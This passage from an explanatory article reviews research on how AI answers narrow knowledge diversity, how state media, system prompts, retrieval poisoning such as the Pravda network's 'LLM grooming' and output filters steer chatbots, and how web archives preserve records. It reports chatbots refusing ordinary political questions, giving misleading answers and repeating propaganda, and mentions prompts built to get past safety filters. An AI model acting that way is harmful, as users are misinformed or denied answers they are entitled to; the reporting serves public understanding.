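| Flood damage | 25 | 5 |
| A new road | 25 | 5 |
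| Hill–Shannon diversity | 4.0 | 1.8 |

Both sets of answers contain four claims, but the lopsided set is only about as varied as a set with two equally common claims. The measure resembles the effective number of sources, except that it does not account for where a claim came from. Ten rewrites of one article would get the same score as ten separate investigations that reached the same conclusion.

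*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2026) used Hill–Shannon diversity to compare 27 language models released between late 2022 and 2025. Each model answered 200 differently worded prompts on each of 155 topics, ranging from democracy to K-pop. It answered each prompt once from memory and once with retrieved web pages, which gave 1.7 million answers across all the models. Software then split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. For comparison, the study did the same with the top 40 Google results for each topic.

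In three of the four model families, newer models gave more varied answers than older ones. Alibaba's Qwen was the exception. But the web pages were still more varied than any model's answers. The pages averaged a diversity of 3,110, which was 18.7% higher than the 2,621 for OpenAI's GPT-5, the model with the most varied answers. The true gap was probably larger, because the 40 pages were a less complete sample of the claims on the web than the answers were of the claims each model would produce. Newer models have come out since, though, and they may have narrowed the gap if the trend continued.

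The comparison is also between two large pools of text, and few people read 40 web pages about K-pop or ask a chatbot about it 200 times. Someone who opens one search result may well meet fewer claims than someone who reads one AI answer.

Retrieval raised diversity by about 70% compared with answers from memory. This is encouraging because chatbots increasingly search the web, but the benefit depends on what they find. Wright and colleagues searched from the United States, and retrieval helped most on topics from countries the results covered well. They warn that the benefit could disappear if AI-written text fills the web.

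Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so repeat the same material. Small models may also score as more varied because they make more mistakes, since the measure counts an invented claim as a new one.

For topics tied to particular countries, Wright and colleagues also compared the models' claims with the English and local-language Wikipedia articles. The claims matched the English article significantly better for five of eight countries, and the local-language article significantly better for none. The prompts were in English, so this doesn't show what someone who asks in Japanese would get.

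The wording of a question can bring out rarer material. Peterson asked several older models what philosophers say human well-being depends on. Asking for lists from a named region, such as the Islamic world, raised the evenness of the answers from 0.55 to 0.86, where 1 means every philosopher or tradition appears equally often. Across all the prompts, the models mentioned Aristotle 4,779 times and Avicenna, one of the most influential Islamic philosophers, 83 times under the two forms of his name that Peterson counted. The models could give the rarer names, but mostly did so for users who already knew which region to ask about.

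### Which topics disappear

A diversity score doesn't show which claims are missing. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) studied this gap in answers about climate change. For eight families of open-weight models, it compared each base model, which has had only its initial training on text, with the version its developer had trained further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, a stage called post-training. The researchers asked for the best solution to the climate crisis in 64 wordings, 50 times each, and sorted the answers into 48 topics.

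After post-training, the models talked much more about renewable energy and less about social and political change, alternative economic systems and nuclear power. The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times higher for large post-trained models than for small base models. Peter and colleagues describe this as "44.7 times more likely", which overstates the difference because odds are not probabilities. For example, if 20% of the base models' answers mentioned renewable energy, the odds would be one to four. Multiplying those odds by 45 gives about 11 to one, or 92% of answers, so a mention would be between four and five times as likely.

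On poverty and homelessness, post-trained models similarly mentioned universal basic income and retraining more often, and reform of landlords or pensions less often.

Part of this narrowing may be reasonable. Many of the prompts asked for the single best solution in one sentence, and a model that follows instructions well should usually name a mainstream one. Base models stray from the question more, which makes their answers more diverse but not more useful. Peter and colleagues acknowledge that some exclusions are desirable, and that someone has to decide which topics are valuable. They tested the models without retrieval. But the direction of the change matters for public debate, because the models favoured technical fixes over political ones. Newer commercial models mentioned nuclear power again and promoted carbon pricing more strongly, but mentioned political and economic change even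 less.

An AI answer can also narrow the meaning of a word. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes cases where a language model picks one meaning for a term that people legitimately dispute. In 2023 an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" asked ChatGPT which books did so, instead of having people review each one. Librarians would probably have argued about the borderline cases, and parents could have challenged their reasons. The paper lists risks but doesn't measure them, so it is unclear how often this happens.

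### Which websites AI search cites

An AI search tool could narrow what people read by citing fewer websites, or by citing the same few every time. Most studies have instead measured how much these tools' sources overlap with those in ordinary search results.

| Study | What it compared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Grossman and colleagues | Pages cited in AI Overviews and pages on Google's first page, for the same query | 18% |
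| Huang and colleagues | The 100 sites that AI Overviews cite most and the 100 most frequent on Google's first page | 68% |
| Huang and colleagues | The same, for an OpenAI model with web search | 25% |
| *Does the Citation Matter?* | Google's top five results for medical questions that the AI Overview also cited | 44% |

The 18% overlap, from 11,500 queries in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026), means that an AI Overview and the first page of search results, each listing about nine web pages, typically had about three in common. The 68% overlap, from 11,000 queries in *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), is higher because it compares whole websites rather than individual pages. Google's two systems mostly draw on the same sites but pick different pages from them.

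AI answers favour some kinds of source over others. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews and Google's Gemini were less likely than ordinary search to use popular, government or educational websites, and more likely to use sites that Google owns. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) similarly found that, for medical questions, AI Overviews favoured commercial health publishers over universities and government services. Sites that block Google's AI crawler also appeared less often in AI Overviews, even though Google can still use their content there. A newspaper that blocks the crawler to protect its articles may therefore lose citations as well as visits.

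AI Overviews also cite ordinary people's writing much less. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that posts on forums, social media and similar sites made up 15% of the references in AI Overviews on science, compared with 56% on the first page of search results. On politics, the shares were 14% and 39%. This may help someone who wants a reliable summary of a scientific finding, but it would also make a resident's photographs of the cracks in the bridge harder to find.

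Some of the narrowing happens after retrieval. Huang and colleagues compared the text of AI answers with the sources they cited, and found that Wikipedia contributed more than its share, while forums and social media contributed less than theirs. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" were 60% rarer in AI Overviews than in answers that an OpenAI model wrote without retrieving documents. This doesn't show that the summaries were more confident than their sources, because the comparison was with another model's answers. A system that has retrieved documents also has less need to hedge. It would be more worrying if a local newspaper wrote that an engineer "may have" warned the county and the summary left out "may have".

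Citations in AI answers are fairly concentrated. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), 25 websites received 28% to 32% of the citations from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and about 16% of those from Microsoft's Copilot. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) used a small sample of queries to calculate the effective number of websites each engine cited, with a formula similar to Hill–Shannon's that gives more weight to the most-cited sites. The results ranged from about 43 for Google to 61 for ChatGPT. These figures don't show whether ordinary search is any less concentrated.

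The worst case of narrowing so far is Baidu, China's best-known search engine. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) compared Chinese-language AI summaries from Baidu and Google. One host supplied 27% of Baidu's references, while Google's most-cited host supplied 7%. Several of Baidu's most-cited hosts belonged to Baidu.

According to *Navigating the Shift* (2026), AI engines rely on the same small set of sources for obscure subjects. This puts the bridge story at a disadvantage, since a small town's bridge is an obscure subject.

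Some evidence is more reassuring. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes an audit by Kirsten and colleagues in which five AI search systems covered about as many topics as Google's ordinary results, though they retrieved very different pages. Citing sources also seems to have become more common. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that 82% of answers from xAI's Grok cited no website, but in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) every Grok answer cited something. The two studies used different questions and setups, which may explain part of the change.

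These studies show AI search replacing one selection of pages with another that tends to favour reference sites and commercial publishers over public institutions and people writing from experience. They don't show that the new selection is always smaller.

### Models that learn from AI text

AI developers train their models partly on text from the web, some of which now comes from earlier models. Training on other models' output can cause model collapse, a loss of quality and variety. Peterson reprints an example from Shumailov and colleagues, who repeatedly trained a small language model on text from its predecessor. They gave each generation the same passage about medieval church towers to continue. The original model wrote about architecture, somewhat inaccurately, while the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

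When models learn from text written by other models, rare claims disappear first. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions an engineer's warning, and a model writes 1,000 new documents, each with the same 1 in 1,000 chance of mentioning it. There is a 37% chance that none of them does (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). In that case, a new model trained only on those documents can't learn of the warning, and neither can later models trained only on its output.

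The word "only" matters because if developers keep the original documents in the training data, the warning comes back each time. Peterson cites theoretical work by Dohmatob and others in which adding real data preserves the original distribution under some conditions. He also cites an experiment by Bohacek and Farid in which a little AI-made material damaged an image model, and later training on real images did not easily repair it. According to *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), developers deliberately train on another model's output because a new model can improve by learning from an older one's answers, though many rounds of this narrow what it can produce.

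We can learn little about commercial models from the experiment with church towers, because developers of those models filter their data and can still use text written before chatbots existed. A dated web archive is useful for finding such text, since a copy of a page from 2015 almost certainly contains no chatbot text.

AI-written text is now harder to avoid in the sources that readers and retrieval software use. Peter and colleagues point to work by Brooks and others on its growth in Wikipedia. *Synthetic Sources?* ran an AI-text detector on pages that AI search engines had cited. On several websites, including one with 62 cited pages, the detector flagged every page. It also flagged 12% of the cited pages from Reddit and 4% of those from PubMed Central, a large free archive of medical papers. Detectors make mistakes, so the 4% could be mostly false alarms, but a site where every page is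 flagged is much stronger evidence of AI writing. When a chatbot cites such a site, readers may mistake another model's summary for an outside source.

### How far the measurements support the models

Peterson's simulation depends on AI answers being narrower than the sources, and Wright and colleagues found that they are. The narrowing they measured seems milder than what Peterson assumed, though a diversity score can't be converted into the kind of cut he made to a distribution. His simulation also depends on people accepting the narrower answers, which take less effort to get. The Google experiment supports this assumption, since people who saw an AI Overview clicked through to outside websites about 40% less often on those searches.

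There is no direct evidence yet that narrowing leads to collapse. In the simulation, each generation starts from the narrowed knowledge it inherits, so variety should fall over time. Wright and colleagues instead found AI answers becoming more varied, but their evidence is about models rather than people. None of these studies tracked what a community knows over several years. Model collapse is the closest real example, and developers can prevent much of it by keeping the original data.

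The best evidence for the model of Acemoglu and colleagues is that people have asked fewer questions on Stack Overflow since ChatGPT appeared, and that Wikipedia has lost some readers and gets fewer new articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Both findings fit the idea that people contribute less when AI answers their questions. Neither shows whether k is near 4, so the evidence supports a decline in shared knowledge much better than it supports a collapse.

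The measurements also don't account for whether claims are true. In Peterson's simulation, every sample from the tails is true information because it comes from the true curve. On the real web, rare claims include neglected facts, honest mistakes and fabrications. A chatbot's Hill–Shannon diversity would rise if it began telling some people that a meteorite had damaged the bridge, and would fall if it stopped repeating a false rumour.

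A better test would start from documents instead of answers. Researchers could collect rare claims that good records support, such as the engineer's warning, and check how often AI answers include them. They would need the inspection file, or a trustworthy copy, to know the right answer.

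## How governments, owners and outside groups steer AI answers

Narrowing can happen without anyone intending it, but an AI system also has several points where people can change its answers on purpose.

| Point of control | Who sets it | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer, choosing from what others have published | Nothing |
| Later training on approved answers | The developer, sometimes to a regulator's standard | A refusal, or an answer in the model's usual voice |
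| System prompt | The company running the service | Normally nothing |
| Retrieval index | The search company, though anyone who publishes web pages can influence it | Links, if the service shows them |
| Output filter | The company running the service | A refusal, or text that disappears |

### State newspapers in the training data

A developer can only train on text that its crawlers can reach, so a government that scripts its newspapers can affect a model without contacting the developer. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced this in China. The researchers took 530,694 newspaper articles based on scripts from the Communist Party's Publicity Department and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of training text derived from Common Crawl,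 for long passages that matched these articles word for word.

About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part and 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned a political leader or institution, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the name. Only 12% of the matching documents were on known government or news sites. The rest were scattered across other websites, where a reader would have trouble recognising the party's text. Like the nine rewrites of the bridge story, they are one source.

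AI companies don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it. They gave commercial models the first half of 20-word phrases typical of the state texts, and the models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases correctly. This rate was at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

To test whether such text changes answers, the team gave Llama 2, a small open-weight model from Meta, extra training on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 articles answered that China is a democratic country. Llama 2's original training included little Chinese text, so its answers were probably easier to change than a commercial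 model's.

The effect also depends on the language of the question. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, with the answers translated so that the assistants could not tell which was which. They judged the Chinese version more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, but only about half the time when the question had nothing to do with China. The gap was wider in larger models. Models also tended to give more favourable answers about a government in the local language than in English if the country's press was less free. This comparison covered 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its main language.

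The comparison across countries shows only a correlation, and people who write in Chinese may be more favourable to China for reasons other than state control. Waight and colleagues concede that none of their six studies is decisive alone. Together, the studies are good evidence that state media affects answers, and the team repeated three of them on the newest models available at publication. The studies do not show intent, and Fortune (2026) notes that there is no evidence that Beijing deliberately manipulated the American models.

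Speakers of smaller languages are more exposed. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collected 118 million state media articles and reports that such articles make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

When newspapers block AI crawlers, state media makes up more of the text the crawlers collect, because state outlets often leave their articles free. If state media supplies 10 of every 100 documents on a subject, and half of the other 90 come from newspapers that then block the crawlers, state media's share rises from 10% to 18%.

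### Approved answers in China

In China, the government influences which answers developers train their models to give. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies must pass a security assessment before launch, and must screen and retrain their models to prevent illegal content. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, an analysis by CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia.

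Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, normally 100 times each. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Wikipedia pages blocked in China and Human Rights Watch reports. They counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it missed the essentials, such as, for a question about Gao Yu, that she is a journalist whom the authorities arrested.

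| Model, asked in Chinese | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | 32% | between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 8% |
| Five models from outside China | 0–3% | 6–10% (GPT models only) |

The difference in refusals is large, but the difference in accuracy comes mostly from DeepSeek, since BaiChuan and ChatGLM were about as accurate as the GPT models. Still, some errors are hard to explain as chance. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Another reply said there was no official information that Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist, and advised the user to obey the law.

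Pan and Xu checked whether Chinese training data or weaker technology, rather than censorship, could explain the refusals. When they asked in English, the gap between Chinese and foreign models remained much larger than the gap between languages, which counts against training data as the explanation. The Chinese models also refused far less on 30 less sensitive questions, which counts against weaker technology. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model released before the rules took effect, but it also came out of a university, which may explain its low refusal rate instead.

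*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compares four Chinese models with four American ones. It can't prove that the rules caused the refusals, and it can't separate the effects of later training from those of output filters, since the law calls for both. The sample is also small. Eight models can be divided into two groups of four in only 70 ways, so even the clearest possible gap would turn up by chance about once in 70 times.

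Russian models show a similar pattern. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), an audit of how models answer questions about political figures, GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often when asked in Russian. The refusal counts may be too high, because the audit sometimes counted a model as refusing when the model had only said that it did not know the person.

American models may have picked up some of the same reticence. The OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026), a machine-written summary in its incident database, describes research in which these models often refused to criticise Xi but readily criticised democratic leaders.

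### Grok's instructions

Retraining a model takes time and money, but the company that runs a chatbot can rewrite its system prompt in minutes. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the instruction, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the company, said an employee had added it without approval.

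On 14 May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim popular on the far right, in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI said someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation to steer its answers on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts and review changes to them more strictly. In July it instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler, and xAI apologised.

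The May and July changes were so crude that thousands of people noticed them. But under the February instruction, someone who asked Grok who spreads misinformation would have received a normal answer with normal links, and no sign that the software had ignored a whole class of sources. The February instruction is also the closest of the three to what an owner might want.

The public has only xAI's account of who made the changes and why. Publishing a prompt helps if outsiders can check that it is the one in use.

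### The Pravda network

Outsiders can influence AI answers that rely on retrieval, because a search index takes in pages from anyone. The company that runs the index can exclude a site, but it might not, even where a government has banned the publisher. The European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik shortly after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Most chatbots still gave users access to content from banned Russian outlets, according to a Reporters Without Borders investigation covered in The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

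The most disputed case is the Pravda network, a group of more than 190 pro-Kremlin websites that a French government agency exposed in February 2024. The network published over 3.6 million articles that year, though few people seem to read them. Several research groups concluded that it was writing for AI systems rather than for people, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims a third of the time. That October, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, reported a far lower figure. The details of NewsGuard's test below come from The Decoder, a German AI news site, and Riddle, a site of commentary on Russia.

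| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false stories that the network had spread | 13 questions: 5 from NewsGuard, 3 on widely debunked claims, 5 on obscure ones |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated the false claim | 33.5% | 5% |
| Linked to the network's sites | 56 answers (12%) | 34 answers (8%) |

The two studies found similar rates of links when the later study's three well-known claims are excluded. All 34 of its answers with links came from the ten narrower questions, which produced 320 answers. That is a rate of 11%, compared with NewsGuard's 12%. Only two of the four chatbots gave these links, Microsoft's Copilot in 28 answers and Grok in six.

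The two studies found different rates of chatbots endorsing the claims, and the choice of topics can't explain the gap. Even if all 21 endorsing answers in the later study came from the ten narrower questions, the rate would be under 7%. NewsGuard's wording probably matters more. Alyukov and colleagues say NewsGuard used prompts designed to get past safety filters, while their own study asked plain yes-or-no questions and requested sources. They also say NewsGuard mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as false. Outsiders can't check this because NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts or its rules for sorting answers. The chatbots' developers may also have reacted to NewsGuard's report in the weeks before the second test.

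The studies also disagree about the cause. Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", subjects that reliable outlets have hardly covered. They argue that if the flood of articles had shaped the chatbots generally, links to the network would have appeared for well-known claims too, and none did. They add that the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not other media cover the subject, which suggests that it isn't deliberately targeting gaps.

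This is persuasive about the chatbots of April 2025, but the two explanations overlap. An outlet that publishes millions of articles will end up as the only source on many subjects, even if it targets none of them. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, distinguishes deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems from stories that spread so widely that chatbots pick them up by accident, but the person reading the answer can't tell which has happened.

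Later tests gave very different results, mostly because they asked different things:

- Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found Russian state-attributed content in 18% of answers to 300 queries in five languages. Loaded questions produced more of it than neutral ones.
- The British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian group under EU sanctions, as InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports. About one in six answers supported the claims, another 31% used them without naming their origin, and 52% rebutted them.
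- Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports a test by NPR and NewsGuard of false stories from China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked them and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

The highest figures are in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the nonprofit Global Disinformation Index (GDI). GDI asked only about subjects that Russian state-aligned sites covered and mainstream outlets did not. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated the contested claim in about 70% of 128 answers. Of the answers that repeated the claim, Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60% and Mistral in 20%. Claude presented it as true in 28% (about a fifth of all its answers) and Mistral in 48% (about a third).

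GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says it had not. The answers ranged from "no evidence" to a plain yes. GDI also tried excluding 191 known sites from Claude's search, which reduced the number of answers where those sites turned up from 30 of 34 to one. But the answers agreed with the false claims about as often as before (10 of 34 in one version and 13 of 34 in the other), possibly because other sites had repeated the claims. The sample is too small to be sure.

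Nobody has yet shown that the Pravda network's articles have changed what a model learned in training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), counted about 40,000 of the network's English pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1, which had finished training before most of those pages existed. The model could reproduce a 2023 RT article on supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word, but not articles from another Russian operation that had nearly 10,000 pages in Common Crawl. A page in Common Crawl may therefore never reach a model, and DFRLab's claim that training data "has already been compromised" is better supported for RT than for the Pravda network.

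If data voids are the main problem, paying for reporting will achieve more than blocking bad sites. A town that loses its newspaper becomes a data void. When someone asks a chatbot about the town's bridge, the answer will come from whoever still writes about it, which may be only the county's press office.

### Answers that vanish

An output filter is separate software that checks the user's question or the model's draft and can block the answer. In manual tests, Pan and Xu found that certain prompts caused Baidu's Ernie Bot to display a message suggesting that the user change the subject and start again, after which the service erased the previous conversation. Their main figures leave out such cases because they queried the models through programming interfaces, so ordinary users may encounter more censorship than the table shows.

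Some filters are meant for safety rather than politics. In the audit of questions about political figures, safety filters made Google's Gemini website refuse to answer more often than other models. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately avoids the company's filter and system prompt, but the model still reflects what it learned in training.

Soviet censors could read a text before it went to the printer, but a chatbot's answer doesn't exist until someone asks for it, and its wording is unpredictable, as ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* points out. A government therefore has to shape the model beforehand or check each answer as it appears. Filters tend to leave a visible gap, but the other methods don't have to.

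Suppose the county runs a chatbot for residents, with a system prompt telling it to describe road closures as the county's press releases do. A resident who asks about the bridge learns that the county closed it after an inspection found structural wear. The answer is accurate but leaves out the engineer's warning. A refusal would at least have told the resident that there was something to look for. The volunteers behind Terminus2049 could save deleted articles because the articles had once been public, but the county's chatbot hasn't deleted anything that volunteers could save.

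Pan and Xu expect chatbot censorship to hurt the least informed people most. People asking about a banned subject for the first time may believe the answer, while those who already know about it may be asking only to test the censorship and lose little when the chatbot refuses. Refusals can also extend to questions that aren't political. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao.

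### Editing or steering

All developers leave some things out of their models' answers, and refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent is not political censorship. The user can see the refusal, the developer can defend the rule in public, and the rule applies regardless of whom it embarrasses. The February instruction to Grok met none of these conditions. It protected two named people, one of them xAI's owner, and xAI had not told users about it.

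Other cases are harder to judge. Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, filtered Russian state propaganda out of the training data for its open model and explained why in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). It cited the Pravda network's output and noted that most Russian-language web content is produced under Russian law. Publishing the reasons makes this closer to editing. But part of the filter works by topic, so it may also remove honest Russian reporting on the same subjects, and users won't know what was filtered out.

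The larger developers say less about how they choose sources. After the Demos study, OpenAI said ChatGPT draws on a wide range of public sources, cites them and filters harmful content, and Mistral said it takes disinformation extremely seriously. Neither explained how it decides which sites to exclude. Anthropic has published a test of whether its Claude models are "even-handed". It compares answers to matching requests from opposite political sides, and Fortune gives the score as 94%. A model could score well on this test and still describe Xi more kindly in Chinese than in English.

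The US government has begun to set terms for the AI models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers of these models may not build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. That December the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts.

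The American order is much narrower than China's rules. It covers only what the government buys, and no company needs permission to launch a chatbot. But officials decide what counts as dogma, and a developer that adjusts its model to keep federal customers will probably sell the same model to everyone else. The order's most useful provision lets a company show that it complies by disclosing its system prompt and test results. However, the company has to disclose them only to the agency, so other users may never see them.

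## What an independent archive needs

People can catch a steered chatbot answer only by comparing it with the original record, so someone other than the publisher and the chatbot's owner has to hold a copy. To be useful decades later, an archive needs a legal right to copy and keep material, a record of each copy's source and date, and several copies under separate control. It also needs regular checks and repairs, steady funding, and a way for people and software to find what it holds.

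### How fast pages disappear

For a study published in 2024, the Pew Research Center sampled nearly a million web pages that Common Crawl had copied between 2013 and 2023, and tried their addresses again in October 2023. It could no longer reach 38% of the pages from 2013, an average loss of about 4.7% a year. Of the pages from 2023, 8% had already gone.

Jonathan Zittrain and two Harvard colleagues tested links in New York Times articles in 2021. They found that 6% of the links from 2018, 43% from 2008 and 72% from 1998 were dead. They also sampled 4,500 links that still worked and found that about 13% led to a page that had changed significantly since the article came out.

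These figures count addresses, and some of the missing pages have only moved. But pages can also disappear much faster than average. *Humming along in an old church, the Internet Archive is more relevant* (Bowman, 2025) reports that six weeks into the second Trump administration, the Internet Archive had listed some 73,000 pages that had disappeared from US government websites since the inauguration. The figure in early tallies was 8,000.

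### The right to copy and the right to keep

Many countries have legal deposit laws, which require publishers to give a national library a copy of whatever they publish. France introduced legal deposit in 1537, and several countries have extended it to the web. Since 2013, six libraries in Britain and Ireland have had the right to copy British websites without asking the owners, but readers normally have to visit one of the libraries to see the copies. Denmark's web archive is open mainly to researchers who apply.

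Legal deposit gives a library a secure right to keep pages but little right to show them, so a chatbot can't retrieve them. A national library also answers to a government, so it is poorly suited to be the only keeper of material that embarrasses that government.

American publishers have to deposit books and periodicals, but no comparable rule gives libraries a general right to copy websites. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit, copies websites by relying on fair use, the part of US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Courts have not settled whether the Wayback Machine as a whole is fair use.

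Courts have ruled on the Internet Archive's book lending. The Archive scanned printed books and lent out one digital copy for each printed copy it owned. In March 2020, when schools and libraries closed for the pandemic, it temporarily dropped that limit. Four large publishers sued that June over 127 books, a sample from the more than 33,000 of their titles in the collection, according to Publishers Weekly's *Internet Archive Copyright Case Ends Without Supreme Court Review* (2024).

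The publishers won their case against the Internet Archive, and an appeals court upheld the decision in September 2024. The court ruled that even one-to-one lending was not allowed, because the scans served the same purpose as the books and replaced sales (Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive*, 2024). The Internet Archive (2024) decided not to go to the Supreme Court and said it would keep removing books from lending when the publishers ask. The case was about giving readers whole books, and it did not decide whether a library may keep a scan that nobody borrows.

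With e-books, the difficulty comes earlier, because libraries mostly rent them. Maria Bustillos writes in CJR's *The Bigger Threat to Books Than Bans* (2025) that publishers supply e-books to libraries through a few distributors, under licences that can expire. One private equity company, KKR, owns the platform behind as much as 90% of library e-book loans. Most newspaper and magazine archives in American libraries come on similar terms. In 2009 Amazon deleted two George Orwell novels from its customers' Kindles because the seller didn't have the rights. Bustillos has a stake in the argument, because she belongs to a cooperative that wants to sell e-books to libraries outright, but she is right that libraries can't preserve books they have to give back.

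### What the copy has to record

Suppose the local newspaper's bridge story first says that an engineer warned the county, and later says only that inspectors noted wear. If the saved copies have no dates, readers can't tell which wording came first. Web archives therefore usually store pages in WARC files, which hold the server's response, the address requested and the time of the copy.

If an archive's January and June copies of the story differ, readers know only that the newspaper changed it sometime in between. They also have to trust the archive's clock and honesty, unless they have the kind of proof that audit logs can give. A second archive with its own crawler helps. According to Crawlback's *Common Crawl archive search*, Common Crawl has copied samples of the web since 2008 and now holds more than 300 billion pages, which overlap only partly with the Wayback Machine's. If both collections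 hold the January wording, a reader has good reason to trust it.

### Six copies and one owner

Suppose six libraries each hold a copy of the inspection file, and each copy has a 5% chance of being lost in any year, about the rate at which Pew's pages disappeared. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all six in the same year is 0.05⁶, or about 1.6 in 100 million. Suppose instead that the libraries share an owner, a law or a funder, and that each year there is a 1% chance that its failure destroys every copy. The yearly risk of losing all six rises to about 1%, or 640,000 times as high.

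| | 1 year | 10 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent copies, lost ones replaced every year | 1.6 in 100 million | 1.6 in 10 million | 8 in 10 million |
| Independent copies, never replaced | 1.6 in 100 million | 0.4% | 62% |
| Lost copies replaced every year, but one shared owner | 1% | 9.6% | 39% |

Six separate libraries that never check their copies will more likely than not lose the file within 50 years. Buying more discs doesn't reduce the risk of having one owner for all the copies, but splitting the same six discs evenly between two unconnected owners would cut that risk to about 1 in 10,000 a year.

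### The Internet Archive's lawsuits and cyberattack

The Internet Archive passed a trillion saved web pages in October 2025, according to its *One Trillion Web Pages Archived* (2025). Edwards (2026), who manages its infrastructure, put its holdings at more than 210 petabytes (210,000 terabytes), growing by 123 terabytes a day. Nearly all of this depends on one organisation, and a lawsuit and a cyberattack in the past few years have each shown how much can go wrong at once.

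Universal, Sony and other music companies sued the Internet Archive in 2023 for copying 78-rpm discs and putting the recordings online. Their complaint listed 2,749 tracks, and the Archive says they eventually demanded $700 million. Its yearly budget is $25 million to $30 million, so an award of that size would have equaled at least 23 years of spending. An appeal on the Archive's *Tag Archives* page described the suit as a threat to everything it preserves, including the Wayback Machine. Music Business Worldwide's *Labels settle copyright lawsuit against Internet Archive over streaming of vintage vinyl* reports that the two sides settled in September 2025. The terms are confidential, so outsiders can't tell what the settlement cost.

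The case had nothing to do with web pages, but it put the Wayback Machine at risk because the same legal body ran both projects. If a separate organisation had owned the record collection, a defeat in court would probably not have affected the web archive.

In October 2024 attackers flooded the Internet Archive's site with junk traffic and defaced it, and someone stole data on 31 million users. Brewster Kahle, the Archive's founder, took the site down to improve its security and said the stored data was safe, according to The Record's *Internet Archive restores several services after website defacement, DDoS attack*. The Wayback Machine was back after about a week. Shortly before the US presidential election, Gizmodo's *The Internet Archive Returns Just in the Nick of Time* reported that the collection had been read-only since 21 October while staff restored other services and worked through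 a backlog of pages. The copies survived, but most people had nowhere else to look for them during the shutdown. Kahle compared the attack with those on other libraries, including the British Library.

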